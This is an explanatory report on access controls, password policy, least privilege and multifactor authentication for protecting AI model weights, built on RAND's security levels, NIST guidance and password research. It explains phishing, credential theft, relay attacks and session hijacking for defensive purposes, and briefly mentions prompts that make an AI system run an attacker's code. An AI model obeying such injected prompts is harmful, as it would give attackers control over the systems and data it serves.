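# Access management, credential policy and least privilege in the protection of AI model weights

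## What is being protected, from whom, and with which controls?

Access management means deciding which people, devices and programs may reach which parts of a computer system, and enforcing those decisions. At a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), some of the most valuable files it protects contain model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. Many of the controls that keep outsiders away from the weights are also common in ordinary offices, such as passwords, a second proof of identity at login, revocable permissions and a separate network for visitors.

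The vocabulary of the subject comes largely from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published the report after interviewing 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It contains a scale of attackers, a matching scale of security levels and a list of measures for each level. Password rules, guest accounts, guest networks and permission tools all appear on those lists, mostly at the lower levels, among the measures a company should take before attempting more advanced ones.

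### Why nobody can recall a copy

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a developer also needs the data and research behind such a model. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of this and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into. The estimated cost of the computing power in 2024 was less than half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is about three-quarters of a word on average. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

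A developer that serves a model over the internet can block dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close a customer's account. These controls run on the developer's own machines, so they don't affect a copy running elsewhere. A company can cancel a stolen password and issue another, but it can't disable stolen weights, because the files work without contacting anybody and their new holder can copy them again. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

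None of this applies to a model whose weights the developer has published, since there is no value in guarding any one copy. Unpublished weights are in some ways easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but the weights of a large model take up terabytes, and most people who use the model never need to read the files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between weights, which a developer can gather on a few secured servers, and research know-how, which is scattered over code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

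### Where the weights sit

Weights earn their keep only in use, and RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to protect them.

In training, programs on a large cluster of processors compute the weights and save copies to storage as they go. In the research environment, staff load a trained model to fine-tune it (train it further for a narrower purpose) or study it. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) gives its users the full weights. In internal deployment, the company's own employees and tools run the model. In public deployment, customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) and receive answers but never the weights. The machines that produce the answers need the weights and have to stay online. In on-premises deployment, a separate organisation holds a copy of the weights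 and runs the model independently, so the protection of that copy depends on that organisation's logins and permissions, however good the developer's own may be.

Copies of the weights can also end up in places nobody planned. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, the speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common until weights were kept only in data centres. At the second of RAND's five security levels, a company already stores weights only on servers with access control and encryption, which rules out laptops, and it either prevents untracked copies or regularly searches its network for them. Without that step, the rest of access management is much less effective, because a permission protects only the copy it is attached to.

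### Authentication, authorisation and least privilege

An engineer who is spending a month fine-tuning one model logs in with a password and a code from her phone. The system uses these to check who she is, which is called authentication. The password and the code are credentials, as is anything else that proves an identity to a system, including encryption keys and the access keys that programs use. When she starts a training job, the storage system first checks whether and how her account may use the model's weights. This second check is authorisation. Under the rule of least privilege, her account has only the permissions her task needs, for only as long as it needs them. She can start jobs on this model but cannot download its weights or open any other model, and her permission lapses at the end of the month.

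Suppose somebody tricks her into giving up the password and the code. Authentication has failed, and the thief can act under her name. But authorisation still limits the thief to what she was allowed to do, which is only to run jobs on one model until the end of the month. If the company had let every engineer read every file for convenience, the same theft would have exposed all of them. Better authentication makes it less likely that a credential ends up in the wrong hands, and least privilege reduces the damage when one does, however the thief got it.

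The training job in the example also logs in, using its own machine credential, and a thief who finds that credential does not need to compromise the engineer.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC), according to the people, time, money, infrastructure and prior access behind a single operation. Each category includes the capacities of the ones below it and has a matching security level (SL), defined by the attacks a system can likely withstand.

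- OC1, amateur attempts: one person with limited professional expertise in security, several days, up to $1,000. A system at SL1 can likely thwart these.
- OC2, professional opportunistic efforts: one broadly capable person with some infrastructure of their own, several weeks, up to $10,000. SL2 likely thwarts most of them.
- OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure, several months, up to $1 million. The category also takes in people inside the organisation, who have far fewer resources but significant access, such as a senior member of the research team. SL3 is the matching level.
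- OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions: 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, and state resources such as legal cover. The top nations can run more than 100 of these a year. SL4 likely thwarts most of them.
- OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions: 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion. SL5 is a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of these.

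The last entry is worded cautiously because in 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that make up the estimated minimum for reaching it, including all the measures for lower levels. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", meant to inform a security team's decisions and not to replace them. Its press release of 30 May (RAND, 2024) likewise presents them as guidelines, not requirements. The report is therefore not a basis for certifying a company as "at SL2", since a company may have an equivalent for a missing measure or may have implemented a listed one badly. The lists can still show whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect.

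How far to trust the experts depends on the security level. They largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. Above SL3 they disagreed fundamentally. Some held that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most of the access controls relevant to this report belong to the lower levels, where the experts agreed most.

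Other documents have since used the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply it to research know-how. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its central term from the scale and is presented as a standard. In 2026, RAND published a set of controls for SL3.

### The access measures at the first three levels

The table lists the access, permission and credential measures in RAND's benchmarks. The middle column covers the organisation's network and its other sensitive assets, and the right-hand column covers the weights.

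| Level | Access, permissions and credentials across the organisation | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Least privilege through a small number of predefined roles; no sharing of devices or accounts; basic password rules; multifactor authentication, usually by text message or app; single sign-on; backup and recovery tools; commercial identity and access management tools; zero trust at the "Traditional" level | Access only for relevant groups of employees; a log of which account accessed the weights and when |
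| SL2 | Strong password enforcement; work network separate from guest network; guest accounts disabled whenever possible; strong access management tools; zero trust at the "Initial" level | Access only for relevant employees, from the internal network or through an encrypted connection to it; multifactor authentication with hardware keys; a record of every sensitive interaction |
| SL3 | 802.1X authentication; zero trust at the "Advanced" level | Stringent limits on who may use which interface to the weights; no persistent access; approval of sensitive code changes by at least two people; security review before sensitive actions |

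Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Single sign-on gives employees one login for the company's systems, so there are fewer logins to attack. In a zero trust design, the system checks every request, and being on the internal network does not grant access. The zero trust levels in quotation marks come from a maturity model by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. 802.1X is a protocol that requires a device to prove its identity before it can join a wired or wireless network.

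SL2 differs from SL1 mainly in thoroughness. At SL1 a company gives everyone in a role, such as engineering, human resources or IT, the same permissions. At SL2 the security team tracks which individuals, devices, services, roles and processes can reach which resources, and frequently removes access they do not need. SL1 passwords typically need eight characters, a number and some capitals. SL2 passwords must be stronger, and RAND gives the example of at least 60 bits of entropy, a measure of how hard a password is to guess. The company also removes guest accounts at SL2, because many organisations do not need them and an attacker can use one as a back door. It can run the guest network on separate equipment or use software to separate it on shared equipment.

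The four SL2 measures on passwords, guest networks, guest accounts and access tools belong to the middle column, with the assets around the weights. An attacker seldom starts at the weights, and an account that cannot open them may still be useful. In RAND's example, an attacker uses an employee's credentials to reset the counters that limit how often a customer may query a model. The attacker can then collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, a method called distillation, without touching the weight files. SL3 adds little to the middle column, and most of its new access rules concern the weights directly.

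### Four attacks on existing credentials

RAND lists 38 ways to gain access to model weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to armed break-ins and a military takeover. Password rules and permissions most directly address the compromise of existing credentials, in which the attacker uses a credential that the organisation issued to someone else. This category contains four attacks, and RAND scored, with the help of its experts, how feasible each one is for each type of attacker.

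| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Password guessing | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Use of exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Widening of access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, 4 means 60 to 80 per cent and 5 means more than 80 per cent.

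Social engineering means getting a person to do something that lets the attacker in. Usually the attacker uses phishing, sending a message that leads an employee to enter their credentials on a fake login page. Even amateurs can send such messages in enormous numbers. RAND mentions a phishing service, sold for $400 a month, that can also defeat multifactor authentication. A more careful attacker tailors a message to one particular employee, which alone was enough to breach Uber in 2022. Such tailoring used to take some human effort per target, but RAND expected language models to take over that work and marked social engineering as an attack whose nature could change very rapidly.

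Password guessing has the same mark. The attacker's software tries default passwords, common passwords, passwords from earlier leaks and combinations built on a name or a telephone number. It can do this at a login page or, much faster, against a stolen file of hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords. An attack costs a few dollars at most. In one collection of passwords that RAND cites, 6 per cent came from the 1,000 most common and 54 per cent from the 10 million most common. Even so, guessing has the lowest score of the four at every level above OC1, and at OC1 it ties with the widening of access. This is probably because its success depends so heavily on the individual password and because a second factor stops the simple versions.

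An attacker does not have to guess a password that someone has left exposed, so a strong password is no safer than a weak one in such cases. In a survey by Keeper Security, which RAND cites, 57 per cent of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes, 49 per cent kept them in unprotected documents and 62 per cent shared them by text message or email. Keeper sells password software, so these figures call for some caution. Programmers also expose credentials in their code. On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, about 5.5 of every 1,000 saved changes contained an unprotected secret such as a password or an API key.

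In the last attack, the attacker has already broken in and controls one machine or minor account. They use it to obtain credentials with wider access, for example by reading passwords out of the machine's memory, recording keystrokes, or trying an employee's leaked private password on the work account. The scores rise fastest for this attack, from 2 for an amateur to 5 for a criminal group. RAND's experts worried in particular about "break glass" access, the far-reaching emergency or compliance permissions that a few people in operations or the legal department may hold. These permissions can bypass several layers of defence at once, and some of the people who hold them are not technically minded. At this stage, passwords matter little compared with how much each account can reach, which least privilege and the tools that enforce it are supposed to limit.

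These four attacks stand out from the other 34 most clearly at the low end of the attacker scale. For an OC2 attacker, the kind SL2 is designed to stop, only five of the 38 attacks score 3 or more, and three of those five are in the table above. The other two are exploiting software that its owner has not updated and using prompts that make an AI system run an attacker's code. States can carry out many more of the attacks, and credentials are only one of dozens of routes open to them. The OC2 scores are the best argument for starting with the ordinary controls, but a company also needs stronger ones because of the range of attacks open to states.

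### How to read the scores

Each score refers to one operation against one target, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises if many operations are likely. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 30 per cent, the middle of the band for a score of 2, three attempts all fail with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so at least one succeeds with a probability of about 66 per cent. A score of 2 is therefore reassuring only if one expects a single attempt, which is less likely with opportunists because they far outnumber intelligence agencies.

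The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because three attackers who send the same kind of phishing message to the same company meet the same defences. If those defences stop one attacker, they will probably stop the others. In the extreme case, where all three succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 30 per cent. The actual chance for a given company lies somewhere between the two figures.

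By the same arithmetic, an attacker can still be likely to succeed when a company closes only one route. Suppose an OC2 attacker tries social engineering, guessing and exposed credentials in turn, with chances at the middle of their bands (70, 30 and 50 per cent), and that the attempts are again independent. At least one works about 90 per cent of the time. If the company only makes its passwords impossible to guess, the figure falls to 85 per cent. If it only stops social engineering, the figure falls to 65 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not RAND estimates, but they suggest that any single measure in the SL2 row is unlikely to protect as well as the whole row.

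These scores count an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several further steps remain. A score of 4 for phishing therefore means that an opportunist has an estimated 60 to 80 per cent chance of making such progress, not of stealing the model. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, not counts of real attacks. Experts differed relatively little on digital attacks, and less on OC1 to OC3 than on states, so the figures for credentials are among the less disputed ones in the report. The figures date from 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, expects AI models to increasingly empower less-resourced attackers, which would raise the scores in the left-hand columns of the table first.

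A more serious difficulty is that the experts' scores do not show how much the SL2 controls reduce risk. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only the commonly available protections, equivalent to SL1, and gives no scores for a company that has adopted SL2. The SL1 company already has basic password rules and ordinary multifactor authentication, and the experts still gave a lone professional a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding with social engineering. RAND expects that the SL2 measures together will likely thwart most opportunistic professionals, but its definition of SL2 does not specify how much strong passwords, a separate guest network, disabled guest accounts or an access management tool each lower the risk. Evidence on that has to come from elsewhere.

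RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks that a system at that level faces. An employee who decides to take the weights does not need any of the four attacks, because the company has already issued them valid credentials. Strong passwords and hardware keys do nothing against such a person. Least privilege helps somewhat, since an employee without permission to read the weights cannot simply copy them, but the SL2 benchmark still gives access to the full relevant development team. RAND first addresses insiders at SL3, where it reduces the number of people with access and prevents even those people from reading the files directly. These measures also work against an outsider who has stolen an employee's login, whom the system cannot distinguish from the employee.

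## What makes a password policy strong?

Besides the 60 bits of entropy, the RAND report by Nevo and colleagues gives other example rules for SL2 passwords. A password must not contain the user's name or similar details. Employees must not share it and must replace it every several months. Research supports requiring strong passwords but gives little support for replacing them regularly. The US government guideline that RAND cites for these rules advises against regular replacement.

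### What 60 bits means

Entropy measures the size of an attacker's search. If a program picks a password at random from N equally likely possibilities, the password has log₂ N bits of entropy, and each additional bit doubles the search. A standard keyboard offers 95 printable characters, including the space, so each random character adds about 6.6 bits. Nine characters give 59.1 bits, just short of RAND's figure, and ten give 65.7. Random words are easier to remember. A common list has 7,776 words, one for each result of five dice rolls, so each random word adds 12.9 bits and five words give 64.6.

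The formula describes how somebody chose the password and can't be applied to the finished string. "Password1!" has ten characters and would have 65.7 bits of entropy if a program had drawn them at random. But a person who likes "password" adds a capital, a digit and a symbol because a website requires them, and attackers know this. *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the password guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same example. Nobody can calculate the entropy of employees' passwords properly without knowing how likely they are to pick each one, and nobody knows that. NIST calls the estimate "challenging" and relies mainly on length. Researchers often use a guess number instead, the number of guesses that cracking software makes before it reaches a given password.

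A login system therefore can't verify that a password an employee made up has 60 bits. To be sure of reaching RAND's figure, the company has to let a program generate the password. Most people would use a password manager, which creates and stores a separate password for each account, so the employee has to remember only the one that opens the manager. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the password chapter of the same guideline, requires login systems to accept password managers. It cites evidence that people who use them tend to have stronger passwords, particularly if the manager includes a generator. That evidence doesn't show how many break-ins a company avoids by buying password managers for its staff.

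### Guessing from a stolen file

An attacker who has stolen a company's file of password hashes can guess passwords offline. Their software hashes each guess and compares the result with the file, with no login system to slow it down. NIST puts the current speed at "many billions of hashes per second". The third column of the table assumes a trillion (10¹²) per second, which is somewhat pessimistic. The last column assumes that the company uses a slow hash, which limits the same attacker to a million guesses a second.

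| Randomly generated password | Bits | Full search at 10¹² guesses a second | Full search at 10⁶ guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 printable characters | 52.6 | 1.8 hours | 210 years |
| Exactly 60 bits | 60 | 13 days | 36,500 years |
| 5 words from a list of 7,776 | 64.6 | 329 days | 900,000 years |
| 10 printable characters | 65.7 | 1.9 years | 1.9 million years |

On average, an attacker finds the password halfway through the search. The first row overstates the strength of SL1's eight-character rule, because employees choose the characters themselves. In an experiment described below, about 45 to 48 per cent of self-chosen passwords under similar rules were cracked within 10¹⁴ guesses, which takes 100 seconds at a trillion guesses a second.

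Slow hashing accounts for the difference between the last two columns. The system uses a hash function that takes a lot of computing for every guess, and the company can increase the amount as computers get faster. The delay is too short for an employee to notice when logging in, but it slows every guess an attacker makes. Making each guess take a million times more computing has the same effect as adding 20 bits of entropy. Slow hashing does little to protect a common password, though, because even the slower attacker can try the million most popular ones in a second.

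The company should also salt its passwords. A salt is a random value that the system creates for each password, hashes together with the password and stores next to the hash. Two employees with the same password then have different hashes, so an attacker has to repeat the work for every account and cannot use tables of hashes computed in advance. NIST requires a salt and a suitable hash function. It also recommends one more step that uses a secret key, which the company stores away from the file, preferably in protected hardware. As long as the key stays secret, guessing passwords from the file is impractical.

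### Guessing at the login page

An attacker guessing online has to send each guess to the company's own system, which can limit the number of failures. If it allows 100 wrong guesses per account per day, or 36,500 a year, the attacker has about a one in 180 billion chance of guessing an account's password of eight random characters within a year. Even the shortest password in the table is far stronger than it needs to be against online guessing.

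A limit of 100 guesses a day per account does little to protect popular passwords. If 6 per cent of a company's employees use one of the 1,000 most common passwords, as in the collection RAND cites, an attacker can open about six accounts in every hundred within ten days. A tighter limit helps, but it also lets anyone lock an employee out by deliberately typing wrong passwords. NIST therefore wants passwords to be hard enough to guess that a system can tolerate a reasonable number of mistakes.

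Password spraying gets around the limit on failed logins. The attacker tries a few very common passwords on every account in the company, as attackers did against Microsoft in 2023. If five of 1,000 employees use one of the three most common passwords, an attacker who tries all three on every account gets into five of them, and no account records more than three failures. The obvious remedy is a blocklist, a list of passwords that the system refuses to accept.

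If an employee reuses a personal password for a work account and that password leaks from another website, an attacker can guess it on the first try, regardless of its length or any limit on failed attempts. A blocklist of leaked passwords catches some of these cases, but only if the leak is public. Having a program generate a separate password for each account avoids the problem.

### RAND's example rules and the NIST guideline

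A footnote to RAND's SL2 password rules refers to SP 800-63B, the NIST guideline on authentication. The 2017 edition was in force at the time, but NIST has since replaced it with *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025). Companies outside government may use the guideline voluntarily. It uses SHALL for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations.

| Subject | RAND's examples | NIST, 2017 | NIST, 2025 |
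|---|---|---|---|
| Forced changes | Every several months (SL2) | "SHOULD NOT" require them periodically | "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically" |
| Composition | Often a number and some capitals (SL1) | "SHOULD NOT impose other composition rules" | "SHALL NOT impose other composition rules" |
| Minimum length | Often 8 characters (SL1) | 8 characters | "a minimum of 15 characters in length"; eight if the login also needs a second factor |
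| Blocklist | No names or other user details (SL2) | Common, expected and compromised values | "known commonly used, expected, or compromised passwords" |

RAND recommends regular changes but cites a NIST guideline that already advised against them. Both the 2017 edition and the current one make an exception, saying that the system "SHALL force a change if there is evidence" that an attacker has learned the password. The 15-character minimum is newer. The 2024 draft, which Schneier reproduced in *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules*, required eight characters and only recommended 15.

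### Do forced changes lock an attacker out?

Regular password changes are meant to cut off an attacker who has learned a password without anybody noticing. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) measured how often a change would do this.

Researchers obtained 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to choose a new password every three months. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol, and could not repeat one from the previous year. The university had not salted the hashes. Using two computers, the researchers recovered 31,075 of the passwords, or about 61 per cent, which suggests that the composition rules gave little protection.

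They then simulated an attacker who knows one of a person's old passwords and wants a later one. Their program made small edits to the old password, such as changing a 1 to a 2, repeating a symbol or moving a block of digits to the front, and combined up to three edits. They trained it on four-fifths of the accounts to determine which edits to try first, and tested it on the rest. It found the later password for 41 per cent of 7,752 accounts, taking on average under three seconds of computing time per success. With a smaller set of edits, suited to a login page, it found 17 per cent in fewer than five guesses on average. The most successful single edit was replacing the first 1 with a 2.

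These figures may overstate how often the program would succeed across all accounts, because the researchers tested only accounts for which they had already cracked at least one password. If the program had failed on every account they left out, its success rate over all 10,374 would have been about 31 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues expected a larger set of edits to do better. They had no data from a comparable system without forced changes, so they couldn't test the common complaint that forced changes make people choose weaker passwords in the first place.

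Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts into fifths by the estimated strength of their passwords. The program succeeded with 54 per cent of accounts in the weakest fifth and 22 per cent in the next, but with 40 to 44 per cent in the three strongest. The researchers suggest that people who have put effort into one good password are unwilling to do so again three months later, though they say this explanation needs further tests. If it is correct, the strict strength requirements that RAND combines with regular password changes make those changes less useful.

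Even so, the program failed to find the new password in 59 per cent of cases, and in those cases the change would have shut the attacker out. The benefit depends on how long the attacker needs. If employees change their passwords every 90 days, a password stolen at a random moment stays valid for another 45 days on average. RAND assumes an OC2 attacker has several weeks for an entire operation, and a thief who reaches the weights has to copy them only once. Against the attackers that SL2 is designed for, the change will often come too late. It could do more against a spy who wants access for years, although the spy will probably have collected other credentials before the password changes.

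RAND's rule has the advantage of not depending on the company noticing a compromise, as NIST's alternative of changing passwords on evidence of compromise does. The objection to regular changes is also much weaker for generated passwords, because the old one gives no clue to the new one and nobody has to memorize either. NIST has the stronger case for passwords that people make up. It warns that regular changes give "a false sense of security" if an attacker knows an earlier password and applies the usual edits, which is what the North Carolina study found. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) also reviews research that challenges the advice to change passwords often. However, the North Carolina measurements are old and come from a single university.

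### What composition rules and blocklists achieve

Requiring capitals, digits and symbols seems to give an attacker more passwords to try, and earlier research found that passwords with more character types were generally harder to guess. But *Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?* (Shay, Komanduri and colleagues) notes that longer passwords with fewer other requirements can be easier to use and sometimes more secure. *Practical Recommendations for Stronger, More Usable Passwords* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that Weir and colleagues studied large sets of leaked passwords and found that larger blocklists strengthened them. Studies of this kind are limited because researchers can delete the forbidden passwords from a leaked set but can't observe what their owners would have chosen instead, which might have been worse.

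Tan and colleagues avoided this by having people create new passwords under different rules. In two online experiments in 2019, they asked paid participants to imagine that their email provider had suffered a breach, to choose a new password and to enter it again a few days later. Both parts were completed by 3,463 participants in the first experiment and 3,014 in the second. The researchers ran several guessing programs on the passwords and recorded the fewest guesses any program needed for each one. They assumed that an online attacker could make a million guesses and an offline attacker 10¹⁴.

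| Rule, with a minimum of eight characters unless stated | Guessed within 10⁶ | Guessed within 10¹⁴ | Participants annoyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other rule | 6.3% | 48.2% | 28% |
| Three character types | 4.5% | 44.8% | 37% |
| All four character types | 5.4% | 48.4% | 35% |
| Blocklist of 96,480 passwords, ignoring capitals | 4.5% | 46.6% | 32% |
| Same blocklist, also ignoring digits and symbols | 1.0% | 41.0% | 35% |
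| Blocklist of 555 million leaked passwords, exact match | 0% | 41.9% | 28% |
| Estimated strength of at least 10⁶ guesses | 1.0% | 48.3% | 33% |
| Estimated strength of at least 10¹² guesses | 0.4% | 13.0% | 44% |
| 12 characters and estimated strength of at least 10¹⁰ guesses (second experiment) | 0.3% | 19.8% | 38% |

Requiring all four character types annoyed more people and gave practically no protection. Tan and colleagues suggest it helped so little because many people already use more types than the rules demand, and because guessing programs have improved most on passwords with several types. In the second experiment, the requirement made passwords weaker. Among people whose passwords the system checked against the 555 million leaked ones, 0.7 per cent chose a password that could be guessed within a million attempts. The figure rose to 3.1 per cent when the system also required all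 four types. This may be because weak passwords with all four types are rarer in leaks, so the blocklist misses them.

The smaller blocklist brought no significant improvement until the researchers ignored digits and symbols in the comparison. Otherwise, someone whose "password" is rejected can just type "password!". *Password Creation in the Presence of Blacklists* (Habib, Colnago and colleagues, 2017) studies how people change a rejected password. It advises administrators to strip digits and symbols before the check and to tell users in words how to improve their choice.

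NIST instead requires systems to compare the entire password with the list, without looking for forbidden words inside it, and sees little benefit in very large lists. In the experiment, comparing whole passwords with a list of moderate size achieved very little. The disagreement is partly about how many guesses an attacker gets. NIST assumes that the login system stops an online attacker early, so a short list covers the few guesses the attacker can make, whereas Tan and colleagues allow a million. The 15-character minimum also excludes most popular passwords by itself. A company that trusts its limits on failed logins can follow NIST exactly. If it has any doubt about them, the huge list of leaked passwords is the safer choice, and in the first experiment it annoyed no more people than having no extra rule.

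A minimum-strength rule replaces the blocklist with an estimate of how many guesses a proposed password would withstand. A small neural network trained on leaked passwords makes the estimate, and the system rejects any password that falls below a threshold. Tan and colleagues recommend the rule in the last row of the table for organisations that worry about offline attacks. It cut the share of passwords guessed in such attacks to about a fifth, much lower than either blocklist did. But that is still a large share for a company that guards model weights, and a generated 60-bit password would withstand more than ten thousand times as many guesses.

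The participants were not protecting real accounts. They also all saw a strength meter that advised them as they typed, so people without one might choose worse passwords. Many real systems have weaker protection than any of these blocklists provides. Princeton's *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (2022) reports that 71 of 120 leading websites accepted all 40 of the very common passwords tested.

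### How a company enforces the rules

The system stores only a hash of each password, so it can measure the password's length, estimate its strength and check it against the blocklist only when an employee sets it or logs in. These checks have to run on the company's server, because an attacker or a faulty program can bypass anything that runs only in the browser. Running them in the browser as well gives employees immediate feedback. After tightening its rules, a company has to check old passwords at the next login or make everyone choose a new one once.

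A company can check passwords against a list of leaked ones by sending part of each password's hash to an outside service, which involves some risk, or by keeping its own copy of the list. Tan and colleagues put the size of a comprehensive list at 30 gigabytes. A Bloom filter, a compressed index, needs only 1.1 gigabytes but wrongly rejects about one acceptable password in a thousand.

Ordinary products support much of this. In Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing company accounts, administrators can set the minimum length and switch off composition rules centrally through Group Policy, according to Netwrix's *NIST password guidelines*. For the remaining checks, Lutra Security's *Known Weak Passwords* mentions zxcvbn, a strength estimator that WordPress uses, and a list of banned passwords that Microsoft maintains for its cloud accounts but does not publish. But central settings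 reach only the accounts in the central directory. Administrators have to set the same rules separately on any router or research tool with its own login, which is one more reason to use single sign-on.

### Attacks that do not depend on strength

An attacker can steal a password of any strength by getting an employee to type it into a fake login page or by recording keystrokes. NIST notes that such attacks are "equally effective on lengthy and complex passwords as they are on simple ones". A password manager that fills in passwords only on the genuine site gives some protection against fake pages, but an employee can still copy the password into one by hand.

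A thief may not need the password. After an employee logs in, the server gives the browser a session token, a temporary credential that the browser sends with every later request so that the employee doesn't have to log in each time. Malicious software on the laptop can copy this token, and whoever holds it can act as the employee without logging in until the session ends. Changing the password doesn't necessarily end the session, so after a theft the company has to cancel the account's open sessions as well.

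## How much does a second factor add?

With multifactor authentication, a thief who has an employee's password still needs something else to log in, usually the employee's phone or a small hardware key. A second factor is therefore most useful when the attacker has already learned the password through phishing or a leak, since even a strong password is no help then. The protection it adds depends on the kind of factor and on how much effort the attacker will spend on one person.

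### Five ways around a second factor

The oldest common method is a code in a text message, which the employee types into the login page. The code proves only that she controls the phone number. An attacker who persuades the phone company to move her number to another SIM card receives the codes instead. The current NIST guideline (Temoshok et al.) restricts the use of codes sent over the telephone network and advises checking for signs such as a recent SIM change before sending one.

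An authenticator app doesn't rely on text messages. The app and the login system share a secret, and each computes the same short-lived code from it, so an attacker can't get the code by hijacking the employee's phone number. But the login system has to keep a copy of every employee's secret, and a thief who steals those copies can compute everyone's codes.

Both kinds of code fail against a relay attack. The employee enters her password on a fake login page, and the attacker's software immediately enters it on the genuine site. When the genuine site requires a code, the fake page prompts her for it, and the software passes it on within seconds. The genuine site then issues the session token to the attacker.

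A push prompt asks the employee to approve the login by tapping a button on her phone. A relay works here too, because she is trying to log in and expects a prompt. An attacker who already has her password doesn't need a fake page. They can trigger one prompt after another until she approves one to make them stop. For this reason, NIST no longer accepts a simple approval. The employee must instead copy a number between the login page and her phone, which she can't do for a login that somebody else started. A relay can still get past this, because the fake page can show her the number.

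Hardware keys and passkeys that follow the FIDO standards stop all three attacks. In the table, "yes" means the attack can get a thief into the account.

| Second factor | Relay through a fake page | Repeated prompts | Hijacked phone number | Session stolen from the laptop | Help-desk reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code from an app | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
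| Push prompt, tap to approve | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Push prompt, number to copy | Yes | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware key or passkey | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### A FIDO login, step by step

FIDO logins use pairs of cryptographic keys. The private key produces signatures, and the public key can only check them. A hardware key is a small device that holds private keys and never releases them. A passkey is a FIDO credential kept on a phone, on a laptop or in a password manager.

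1. **Registration.** The employee logs in to the genuine site and adds her hardware key. The device creates a new key pair for that site and links it to the site's address. The site stores the public key.
2. **Challenge.** At the next login, the site sends her browser a long random number that it has never used before.
3. **Signature.** The browser passes the challenge to the device, together with the address of the page she is actually on. She touches the device, and it signs the challenge and the address with the private key for that site.
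4. **Check.** The site uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the signed address is its own.

If a user is on a fake page whose address differs from the real one by a single letter, the attacker can fetch a fresh challenge from the real site and pass it to her browser. But the browser fills in the address itself, and the page can't change it. Her device has no key for the false address, so it signs nothing. Even if it did sign, the signature would contain the wrong address and the real site would reject it. An old signature wouldn't work either, because the next login has a different challenge. A thief who breaks into the site finds only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

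This works even if the employee notices nothing wrong. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standards, quotes a draft NIST definition of phishing resistance that requires protection "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber".

Many passkeys synchronise between a person's devices through a cloud account, so the private key has to be able to leave the device. Anyone who takes over the cloud account may obtain the passkey. NIST bars synchronised keys from the highest of its three assurance levels, and a company that guards weights has good reason to bar them too.

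### What Google and Microsoft measured

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed comparison of second factors. It covers more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts between February and May 2018. The researchers, from Google and New York University, started with lists of stolen credentials, looked for the thieves' logins in Google's records and checked what happened when Google asked for further proof. Google asked for this proof whenever a login looked suspicious, and most of the accounts did not have a permanent second factor.

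| Further proof | Bots | Mass phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Code from an app | 100% | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Push prompt | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Hardware key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Two attempts, both stopped |
| Naming the phone number on file | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Naming the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% | Too few cases |

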